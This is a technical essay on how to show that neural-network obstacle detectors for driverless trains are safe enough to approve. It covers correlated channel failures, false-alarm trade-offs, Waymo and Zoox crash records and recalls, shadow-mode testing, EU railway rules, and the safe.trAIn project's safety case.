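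Two channels can rely on different pixels and still miss the same person. One might recognise people by their legs and the other by the outline of the head and shoulders, yet both could miss a person in a dark coat at dusk. The test can also overstate dependence. When two good channels detect the same person, the essential pixels should mostly lie on that person in both cases, so the test would find a strong dependence even if the channels' rare misses were independent.

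Applying the chi-squared test to the misses themselves would be more direct. For two channels and N encounters, the test statistic is Nρ², and a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false positive declares a dependence when the statistic exceeds 3.84. A test with fewer than about 4,300 encounters would therefore often fail to detect a correlation of 0.03. A test of that size is feasible, since each channel would miss about 170 obstacles.

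But even if the correlation between pairs is low, all six channels can still miss together too often. Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind that no camera channel recognises, such as a person under a tarpaulin the colour of the ballast, and all other misses are independent. The correlation between any two channels is then only about 0.002, but all six miss at least one obstacle in 10,000. The hazard rate is 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 80 times the target. To meet the target, such obstacles must be rarer than about one in 800,000, and showing this by random testing would again take about 2.5 million encounters.

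Fog is the only shared cause that Gleirscher and colleagues discuss in detail. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images no longer contain recognisable shapes and to report a fault, which stops the train. This is plausible for dense fog. In light fog, a nearby mast may stay sharp while a person 400 m away disappears, and this check would then not trigger a fault report in either channel.

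They also note that EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults. If one circuit board burns out, a second board with its own power supply normally keeps working. But a second copy of a network will also miss an obstacle that the first has not learned to recognise.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

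The case for independence is stronger for sensors that work on different physical principles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour for cars and argues that the errors of cameras, lidar and radar are approximately independent.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. In a simplified version of the system's design, three channels (camera, lidar and radar) each check for obstacles, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two request one. The developers train the channels on separate datasets.

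An example with invented numbers shows how testing each channel separately reduces the number of encounters needed. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 people. With a flat prior, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the same person is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A test of the whole system would need about 100,000 encounters without a miss to give the same estimate. But with a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of channels, the probability would be 25 to 50 times higher, depending on how often all three miss together.

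Werling and colleagues don't assume that the channels fail independently when they estimate the final risk. They warn that radar and lidar can both fail to distinguish a stationary object from the background. This is a serious weakness on a railway, where a fallen tree or a stranded car does not move. Their method is to identify the shared causes of failure, measure how each one affects each channel, and combine the results in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which variables influence which others and gives a probability distribution for each variable.

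Shared conditions can correlate two channels' misses even if the channels have nothing else in common. Suppose each channel misses 0.1% of obstacles in good light and 10% in bad light, a tenth of encounters take place in bad light, and the channels' misses are independent within each kind of light. Each channel misses 1.09% overall, so a tester who ignored the light would expect both to miss the same obstacle in 0.012% of encounters. The actual rate is 0.1%, over eight times as high. A tester who measures the two kinds of light separately gets the right answer.

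This works only if the tester has found every important shared cause. Data from real streets suggest that splitting encounters by distance alone is not enough. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector over the same scenes from the nuScenes road dataset and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. They do not report failure correlations, but their percentages are enough to calculate them.

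| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Up to 10 m away | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

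Adding the camera to the lidar reduced the share of pedestrians missed from 51% to 37%. But the correlation was too high even within 10 m, where it was lowest. It was 16 times the 0.01 that already removes most of the saving for two channels. The correlation also rose with distance, which is unfavourable for trains. At 800 m, beyond the usual range of lidar, the lidar would miss nearly everything, and the camera would in effect be the only channel.

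The exact values would differ for a safety system. Both detectors missed far more objects than a safety channel is allowed to. This was partly because Cao and colleagues scored single frames and accepted a detection only if its confidence and its overlap with the labelled box were high enough. A detector that finds nearly everyone might miss people only in unusual cases, and those misses could be more or less correlated than the ones in this study. Cao and colleagues also left out radar, weather and false alarms. The general pattern persisted when they used weaker detectors, though the percentages changed.

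Some shared causes lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists software faults, such as frozen frames and delays, that corrupt the data before the system combines it. It also warns that wear or a shifted sensor, together with outside disturbances, can produce faults that resemble ordinary clutter, and that monitors designed for single faults may miss them. It recommends dedicated fault detection in addition to redundancy.

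### The price in false alarms

A system that brakes when any channel reports an obstacle also brakes for every channel's false alarms. The next table compares three voting rules for three independent channels, each of which misses 4% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in one in 10,000 clear scenes.

| Channels that must report an obstacle | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0064% | 3 in 10,000 |
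| At least two | 0.47% | 3 in 100 million |
| All three | 11.5% | 1 in a trillion |

Werling and colleagues chose the two-out-of-three rule so that a single false detection can't trigger an emergency stop, which is dangerous on a road when another car is close behind. The rule lengthens the safety test from 385 encounters to about 6,500. To meet the freight-train target with independent misses, each channel may miss only one obstacle in 1,600, instead of one in 94 when any channel can stop the train. Correlated false alarms weaken the protection against false stops, for example if a sheet of metal foil blowing across the track causes false detections in both the radar and the lidar.

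The Bremen design does the opposite, because a report from any one of its six channels stops the train. The German proposal allows at most 10⁻⁴ false brakings per hour. If the channels' false alarms rarely coincide, each channel could cause only one false braking in 60,000 hours, or about 2.2 billion frames at ten frames a second. Gleirscher and colleagues do not calculate a false alarm rate, because their model contains only encounters with an obstacle or with degraded sensor data, not a clear track.

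A channel that misses only 4% of obstacles may raise far too many false alarms to meet this limit. The developers would then have to raise its detection threshold, and it would miss more obstacles. If each channel's miss rate rose to 12%, the six-channel hazard rate would be 3⁶ (729) times as high, even if the channels were fully independent. The resulting rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is above the target.

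Testers can at least measure the complete system's false alarm rate directly, because clear track is plentiful. Under the zero-failure rule, showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours without a false alarm. A hundred trains running continuously in shadow mode could collect those hours in about two weeks.

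## Records from vehicles in operation

Driverless cars have driven far enough on public roads to settle some questions that testing before release could not. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are approximate, and some are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages.

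| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Single-vehicle crash with an injury | 72 | 2 | 97% |

Three serious crashes are a small number, but chance can't explain the difference from 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends up to 8.8, so the reduction is at least about 85% if the benchmark is right. Individual cities can have too few miles to rule out chance. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

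Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles. Kalra and Paddock's lowest threshold for deaths was 275 million miles with none occurring, and a test that allows one death needs 435 million. Waymo's total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, according to Waymo (2026), and more than 271 million at the end of June. If the cars' true death rate were 80% below the human rate, they would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allows two deaths in 580 million miles. At about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would cover that distance by the end of 2027. Showing an improvement of only 20% would take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at the same pace.

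For comparison with the freight train, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 11 million hours at 25 mph. That is roughly a third of the failure-free hours required for a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and Waymo's hours included failures.

### The human side of the comparison

Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes and annual mileage in the counties where it operates. It covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have higher crash rates. It also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction relative to the benchmark would fall from 82% to 74%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries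 have no such correction.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compares automated cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Operators of automated cars had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 on record. Comparing all 736 with human police reports would have made the automated cars' crash rate look more than four times as high.

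Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 81% for injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure, but only 35% for all reportable crashes in San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reports that the cars rear-ended other vehicles at a 91% lower rate. This is some of the better evidence on detection, because a car that often failed to detect stopped traffic would be unlikely to have so few of these crashes.

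Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from all US operators that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was injured in 28% of these crashes and in 44% of those where the driverless car was occupied, compared with 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied and its injury crashes had risen in the same proportion, from 28 to 44, its reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 72% instead of 82%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy in empty cars too, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

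The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because there are no public data on their mileage.

Other operators have published much less. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had driven 3 million miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). It predicts its crash risk from simulation, closed-course tests and road driving, and compares the prediction with human crash data. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) explains that Zoox adjusts those data for the speeds of the roads it uses. Zoox vice president Qi Hommes says the 3 million miles give "quite a high confidence" in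 the prediction. At the benchmark rates Waymo uses, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes over that distance, but only 0.6 crashes with serious injuries. The mileage can therefore support a prediction about minor injuries, but not about serious injuries or deaths.

According to EVMagz, the Chinese company Baidu has covered 190 million km without a driver and reports one airbag deployment per 12 million km. The airbag rate is Baidu's own figure and is not compared with a rate for human drivers.

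### Failures that earlier testing had not settled

Crash records reflect the performance of the whole vehicle. They don't give the detector's miss rate, because operators publish the miles their cars drove but not the number of pedestrians they encountered, and because a car can fail to detect someone without hitting them. Accident and recall files are more informative about detection.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes an evening crash away from a crosswalk, with a human operator at the wheel. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path, according to a passage quoted in Bus & Motorcoach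 News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It classified her variously as a car, a bicycle and "other". The newsletter article *Blind Spot* explains that each time the label changed, the system started tracking her afresh and so lost the evidence that she was moving towards its lane. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. By then it was too late to brake, and the operator was looking away.

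Uber had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system might still have scored well in a test on single frames, since its sensors detected an object in time. It failed at connecting one frame to the next, which only a test on whole encounters can reveal.

In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley even though it had detected the pole and identified it correctly, according to the commentary *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024). The recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), reports that all 672 recalled cars had the same fault and lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road with no hard edge marked around it on the map, the software gave it a low damage score, it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made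 the car keep away. A pairwise test list would cover every pair of these conditions but could easily omit the combination of all four.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 16 collisions between Waymo's cars and chains, gates and similar barriers across the road from December 2022 to December 2024. No one was injured. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers. Dividing the roughly 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS study by 16 gives about one collision per 3 million miles. At that rate, a team that drove 3 million test miles would have more than a one in three chance of never seeing such a collision, and would need about 9 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

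The more recent freeway recall shows that failures can be strongly correlated across a fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes seven Waymo cars that drove between cones into freeway construction in the San Francisco area on 18 May 2026. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Calculations that treat every mile as an independent trial underestimate the risk of such shared failures.

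### Shadow mode

Railways can collect evidence in ordinary service by running a detector in shadow mode, where it records what it would have done while a driver controls the train. This measures false alarms well, because people can check every recorded alarm and the track is nearly always clear. It also reveals technical faults, such as frozen images or software that takes too long to process a frame.

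Misses are harder to find because nothing in the log flags a missed person unless the driver reacts or another sensor records them. Suppose a train passes 100 people on or near the track. The driver notices 60 of them, and the detector misses 3 of those 60. The driver overlooks the other 40, who are mostly far away or in the dark, and the detector misses 20 of them. The log then shows a miss rate of 5% (3 of 60), but the true rate is 23% (23 of 100).

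The problem is worst at night, when drivers see least. Analysts can find some missed detections by playing the recording backwards from a moment when a person is close and easy to see, then checking when the detector should first have reported that person. An extra thermal camera or a camera at a level crossing can reveal more of them. Neither method finds a person who never appears clearly on any sensor.

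Records from a detector in shadow mode also can't show what would have happened if the detector had been in control. For example, when the driver sounds the horn and the person steps away, the log doesn't show whether the detector would have sounded the horn in time.

AutomatedTrain ran one of its detectors this way in Stuttgart. Deutsche Bahn's 88.2 minutes of labelled recordings could serve much the same purpose, but only a much larger trial would collect a useful number of encounters. The Serbian drivers reported about one collision or near miss each every two years. At that rate, assuming each driver drove 1,500 hours a year, 100 trains running day and night would record about 290 a year. This is close to the 300 needed to show a miss rate of no more than 1%, but far below the 2.5 million that the freight-train target requires. The drivers counted only the incidents they noticed, and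 some involved animals or vehicles.

### When the software or sensors change

Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. The pooled record shows how its service has affected road safety so far, but an approval body wants to know about the version that will run next. A new release may fix the problem with gates and chains and introduce a different fault. New sensors can weaken the older evidence further, because they change the images that reach the network. Developers can't simply replay old recordings through the new system, because those recordings don't show what the new sensors would have registered.

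A large fleet can quickly replace some of the evidence from earlier software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four urban areas by the end of 2025. In the next six months, Waymo drove about another 92 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 350 injury crashes over those 92 million miles, including 19 serious ones, which is enough to assess both categories without older data. A release in service for one month would cover about 15 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have 58 injury crashes but only 3 serious ones. To assess deaths, the assessor would still depend on data from earlier versions.

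One way to give partial credit is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one:

equivalent miles = new miles + w × old miles

If w is one-fifth, the 170.7 million older miles count as 34 million, which brings the total to 126 million. Insurers use a related method called credibility weighting, in which the estimated rate is Z times the rate observed in the new conditions plus (1 − Z) times the rate expected from earlier experience. If a fleet had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in its old cities and 1.2 in a new one, a Z of 0.3 gives an estimate of 0.83. Z rises towards 1 as the fleet collects more data in the new city.

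With both methods, someone must justify the weight. Developers can support a high weight by showing that the old and new versions give the same answers on the same recordings and staged encounters, and by limiting how much of the system they change. But a good record on the old version lowers the estimate even when the change has made the system worse. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by requiring extra miles after a change.

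The type of change also affects whether earlier miles remain valid. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected water on a flooded road but only slowed down, and drove into it. The company then excluded further weather conditions and places from its operation while it worked on the software, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way leaves earlier miles in the remaining conditions valid, but extending it does not. The freeway construction recall followed an extension to freeways from city streets, where nearly all the published safety evidence came from.

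Zoox repeats its overall risk calculation before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operating procedures, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The calculation can include only hazards that somebody has anticipated. In June 2026, a Zoox car drove into heavy smoke at a fire. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that the software might not detect such smoke, and that Zoox found no other such event in its experience.

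### Release in stages

The strongest statistical evidence becomes available only after the approval it is meant to support. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. If regulators had first required 275 million driverless miles, Waymo would not have reached that total until the middle of 2026, even at the pace it achieved with paying passengers. Without approval, it would not have had that passenger service to collect the miles.

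Staged release, which Bishop and colleagues propose, reduces this problem by limiting the harm a bad system can do before someone notices. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet that matched it would average fewer than one injury crash in its first 200,000 miles. A fleet with ten times that rate would average seven or eight, and the operator could stop it. Zoox also started with a small fleet and compared the fleet's record with the company's predictions.

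The obvious objection is that the public bears the risk of the test, including pedestrians who, unlike passengers, have not agreed to take part. After the Tempe crash, a critic quoted in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* accused those responsible of "playing fast and loose with people's lives". The US also has no federal performance standards for automated cars, as Axios notes, so the companies that profit from a release largely decide when it is safe enough.

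Waymo replies that delay also harms people. It cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is strong for expanding a fleet that already has a good record, but weaker for the first release, when nobody yet knows whether the cars are even slightly safer, and the people they injure may not be the ones who would have benefited. For a first release, the operator needs evidence from staged tests and simulation, and it needs to start with a small fleet and commit to stopping at a stated number of failures.

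The benefits and risks in this argument are different on a railway. Lahneche and colleagues estimate that drivers prevent only about 12% of collisions, so a better detector could save some lives, particularly at night, but delaying it might lose fewer lives than a delay on the roads would. The added risk from a bad detector is also limited. By the same figures, a train that detected nothing would have about one extra accident every 6,700 hours, and many of these accidents would involve animals or trees. Ten such trains running day and night would have one extra accident about every four weeks.

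Railways also get less warning from minor incidents. A car that detects people late will probably have some low-speed collisions before a fatal one, whereas a train at 120 km/h is likely to kill the first person it hits. The operator therefore has to monitor late detections rather than injuries. It can start at 40 km/h, as AutomatedTrain did, or keep a driver in the cab until the detector has recorded enough encounters.

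## What approval bodies ask for and how safety cases answer

A driverless train needs authorisation to run on the European Union's main lines. As part of the application, its maker must assess the risks using the method in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*. The regulation applies to significant changes, which include removing the driver, and requires an independent body to check the assessment. Tagiew and Balaji explain that the regulation covers obstacle detectors because European rules class them as part of the train's control equipment.

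A maker can justify a risk by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe (a reference system), or estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a limit. It can also combine these methods. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no generally accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning in any industry. They also consider driverless metros too different to serve as a reference for most purposes, because metros run on protected tracks. The remaining options are to compare the system with a human driver or to estimate the risk explicitly.

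For some technical failures, the explicit route has fixed limits, called design targets, which are covered in a guide from the EU's railway agency, ERA. A failure that could directly cause an accident with several deaths may occur at most once in 10⁹ operating hours, and one that would typically affect very few people at most once in 10⁷. The second limit has the same value as the Bremen group's target for freight trains. But a detection failure causes an accident only if there is an obstacle, so the analyst also needs to know how often obstacles occur. Thomas and Conrad report that one such analysis, by Braband and colleagues, arrived at levels from SIL 1 up to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The hazard rates for SIL 1 are 100 times those for SIL 3, so a failure-free test has to be 100 times as long for SIL 3 as for SIL 1.

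### The driver as a reference system

Under the regulation, a reference system must have an acceptable safety level that would still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can meet these requirements because the regulation asks for similar functions, not identical ones. A detector has to copy only the driver's functions that it takes over. Tagiew and Balaji work at a research centre attached to the German railway authority, but state that their paper is not an official position.

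On their reading, an ordinary colour camera counts as similar to the human eye, so a camera-based detector needs only a fairly simple comparison of performance. If the detector uses different sensors, the maker has to show at least the same safety through another reference system or one of the other two routes. Thermal cameras and lidar therefore make the legal comparison harder, even though they could help most at night, when drivers see least.

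There is also no agreement on how well drivers perform. Thomas and Conrad describe a simple approach that assumes one human error in 1,000 hours and leads to a strict target. They contrast it with the finding that drivers prevent only about 30% of collisions even in good visibility, and conclude that using drivers as a reference needs rethinking. The choice of measure can greatly change the number of test encounters needed. If a driver misses one obstacle in 100, the detector needs about 300 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it performs at least as well. If the detector only has to prevent 28% of collisions, three successful stops in three approaches are enough.

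### Why the railway software standard leaves out neural networks

European railway engineers mainly use three related standards. EN 50126 covers the life cycle of a system, EN 50129 the safety case for signalling electronics, and EN 50716 the software. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens from January 2022 to March 2025, examined whether a manufacturer could use these standards for a driverless regional train. The testing company TÜV Rheinland was one of the project's assessors. In its final report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, Röhrig (2025) finds that EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply to the complete system even if it contains a neural network.

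The gap is in EN 50716, whose table of software techniques marks artificial intelligence and machine learning "not recommended" for SIL 1 to 4. A developer can depart from the table by justifying it for the particular application. But Röhrig points out that the developer would also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements for activities and documents.

Thomas and Conrad explain why those requirements do not fit neural networks. A reviewer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it implements, but nobody can do this for one of a network's adjustable numbers. Testers usually check that their tests are complete by measuring how much of the code has run and investigating any part that hasn't, but this fails too. A typical neural network puts every image through nearly the same sequence of calculations, so one randomly chosen picture can execute most of the code.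 The tester would get a high coverage figure without learning whether the detector recognises people.

Röhrig concludes from this that engineers can find a network's errors only by testing, whereas they can prevent many errors in conventional software by careful design or find them by analysis. The safety case therefore relies more heavily on tests, although no test can cover every situation.

The project also searched more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents for rules, as Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß report in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of Siemens' rail division. For most of them, there was too little practical experience to recommend how to apply them at a particular safety integrity level (SIL).

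### What the rules in other fields ask about data

The best-known documents from outside the rail industry are two road standards (ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800), the American standard UL 4600, the UN's rules for automated lane keeping, a concept paper from the European aviation regulator EASA, and the EU AI Act. The table lists the edition of each.

| Document | Scope | What the maker has to show about data or tests |
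|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles, hazards without a component failure | That the remaining risk is acceptable, at a confidence level the maker chooses |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Machine learning in road vehicles | How it specified and collected the training and test data |
| UL 4600 (2023) | Automated vehicles and similar products | A safety case that includes the coverage of the training and test data |
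| UN Regulation 157 (2021) | Automated lane keeping | Results of track and road tests, and an audit of the maker's documents |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 (2024) | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Data that are complete and representative, with separate sets for training and testing |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk AI | Data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |

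These documents all leave the maker to choose the size of a dataset and justify it. This makes sense because the right size depends on the safety target and the operating conditions, and a number of images that suits a depot would be unsuitable for a high-speed line. But it also means that a maker can't prove compliance by counting images. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to develop a safety argument but doesn't specify any safety requirements that the system must fulfil.

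Röhrig does not think the aviation guidance can be applied directly to trains. EASA's paper covers systems that work alongside a person, while the train's detector has to replace one. Aviation also had no finished process standard when Thomas and Conrad checked in January 2025, although the industry had planned to publish one, ED-324, by the end of 2024.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves rail, road vehicles and aviation to their own laws, but it requires EU lawmakers to take its rules on high-risk systems into account when they write new rules for those sectors. The Act's data requirements would therefore apply to train makers through future railway rules. Meller and colleagues instead expect the Act's requirements to feed directly into the development and approval of train detectors.

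### safe.trAIn's function and its 1% target

safe.trAIn's detector had two tasks, to find people on the track and to find obstacles large enough to endanger the passengers, such as cars, trees and rocks. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, notes that the existing German rule for drivers is about preventing harm to the train. He describes the detection of people as "probably needed for public acceptance". The project nevertheless started with people, because more data were available for them, mostly from road traffic. It turned to large obstacles only in its second half.

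The software divided the area ahead into three zones. It merely tracked objects in the outermost zone, prepared to react to objects in the middle zone, and triggered an immediate safety reaction to any object in the zone closest to the train's path. To build it, the team had to quantify what drivers judge by common sense, such as how far away the system must detect an object of a given size and brightness. Railway operators would supply the lists of objects that do and do not require a reaction.

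Meller and colleagues derive a target miss probability of 1% per encounter from event trees, which are diagrams of how a missed obstacle can lead to harm, and equate this target with SIL 2. They also cite a 1993 dissertation on human error on the railway, which puts the driver's error probability at 1%.

The partners disagree on what supports this figure. Zeller presents it as a comparison with the driver, while Thomas and Conrad list it under explicit risk estimation. Meller and colleagues write that the earlier project ATO-RISK confirmed the SIL 2 classification. Röhrig considers ATO-RISK's risk analysis only partly applicable, because it uses a scoring method from a German draft standard that has little standing in the rest of Europe. The method also gives credit for periodic checks of safety equipment, which can reveal a broken part but not that the network never learned to recognise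 a certain object.

The link to SIL 2 is also weak because it depends on how often trains meet dangerous obstacles. Engineers may classify a safety function by its failures per demand, instead of per hour, if demands occur no more than once a year. SIL 2 then requires a failure probability below 1%, so the 1% target lies exactly on the border with SIL 1. Meller and colleagues assume that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. At the hourly rate estimated earlier from the Serbian drivers' reports, a driverless train running 5,000 hours a year would meet about 1.7. A 1% miss probability would then mean 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, 33 times the freight-train target.

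The practical attraction of 1% is obvious, since about 300 encounters without a miss are enough to support it.

### The data and the test evidence

The team trained its networks on public datasets such as OSDaR23 and on recordings from earlier Siemens projects. For testing, Siemens drove an equipped vehicle towards dummies of people and cars on a closed line in Spandau, and BIT Technology Solutions produced synthetic images. The tests ran in a "virtual test field", which fed real and synthetic recordings to the detector and calculated its scores. Tests of the complete train were outside the project's scope.

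Röhrig reports, as do Meller and colleagues, that missing test data delayed even this limited programme, and the project received three extra months. The assessors could begin their sample assessment only near the end.

Zeller equates the miss probability with one minus recall, measured on a set of scenarios. This holds if each scenario counts once, as a whole encounter, and the scenarios occur in the same proportions as in service. A recall of 99% over single frames would therefore not show that the detector meets the 1% target, and neither would detecting all of a hundred dummies in good weather.

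### The structure of the safety argument

Meller and colleagues base their safety case on five kinds of evidence: a suitable development process, different detection channels, an understanding of why the networks produce their outputs, tests, and monitoring in service. They expect each to make up for weaknesses in the others.

The more detailed argument starts from a list of 22 known weaknesses of machine learning, such as wrong labels, too little variety in the data and unreliable behaviour in rare situations. For each weakness, the team works out what it means for a regional train, turns that into checkable requirements and collects the evidence. For wrong labels, the team split the goal of accurate labels into three subgoals and drew evidence from manual inspections, automatic checks and experiments on how label errors affect the network. A diagram links each goal to its evidence. Fraunhofer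 IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes the institute's leading role in developing this part of the case.

The hardest step is deciding when the evidence is good enough. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it is often unclear how a weakness affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to choose the thresholds by judgement. Zeller and Schnitzer also do not claim that the list is complete.

By their account, suitable methods exist for 17 of the 22 weaknesses. They consider one irrelevant, a change over time in what counts as an obstacle, because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The project could not show that it had dealt with the other four:

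- the difference between synthetic and real data
- unreliable behaviour in rare situations
- the uncertainty of the network's answers
- changes in the scenes that the train meets over the years

These four are especially important because they determine whether test results apply to the real line. The last one would include new vehicles such as e-scooters.

Thomas and Conrad add that many statements in such a case are neither simply true nor false, and recommend stating how uncertain each one is. A short calculation shows why. If an assessor is 95% sure that the maker has dealt with each of the 21 relevant weaknesses, and the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 34% sure that the maker has dealt with all of them. If the assessor is 99% sure of each, the figure is 81%. Real doubts overlap, and not every remaining weakness makes a train dangerous, but a case built on many fairly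 convincing arguments can still be weak.

### What the assessors concluded

Meller and colleagues report that the assessors found the approach plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. Röhrig, writing for one of those assessors, is more critical and reports that in the first tests the detector did not yet perform well enough for its intended use, and that the safety case was in many respects not yet convincing. Röhrig does not give the measured miss rate.

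The objections concern the choice of acceptance thresholds, the number of tests and whether the tests represented real service. Röhrig also doubts the value of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network most, because their interpretation is subjective. Nobody examined whether the software tools used for training could introduce errors. The project considered separate detection channels for redundancy but did not fully implement them, and it remained unclear whether combining the components improved overall performance.

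Röhrig still considers the method promising and the use of machine learning possible in principle. The manufacturer would have to carry out the same steps more fully and precisely. But this kind of assessment relies less on checking against rules and more on the assessor's expertise, so two competent assessors could reach different conclusions.

The project added a "section 2½", which a conventional safety case would rarely need, to the technical safety report that EN 50129 requires. This section covers dangerous failures that testers have found and developers cannot remove, often because retraining the network to fix one failure may cause others.

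The project also produced two published specifications. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for artificial intelligence on railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an operational design domain. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, companies and test centres can rely on the second to define an application's limits. Both should help makers and assessors understand each other, but neither provides the missing code of practice. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, September 2025) still found no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception.

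### A road safety case for comparison

In 2023, Borg and colleagues published a full safety case for SMIRK, an emergency brake that detects pedestrians in front of a simulated car. They followed AMLAS, a general method from the University of York that starts with a safety goal for the vehicle and derives the evidence needed at each stage of development. SMIRK's operational design domain is very restricted, yet the article is 69 journal pages long. Zeller and Schnitzer comment that the argument is huge and that it is still unclear whether it is complete or detailed enough.

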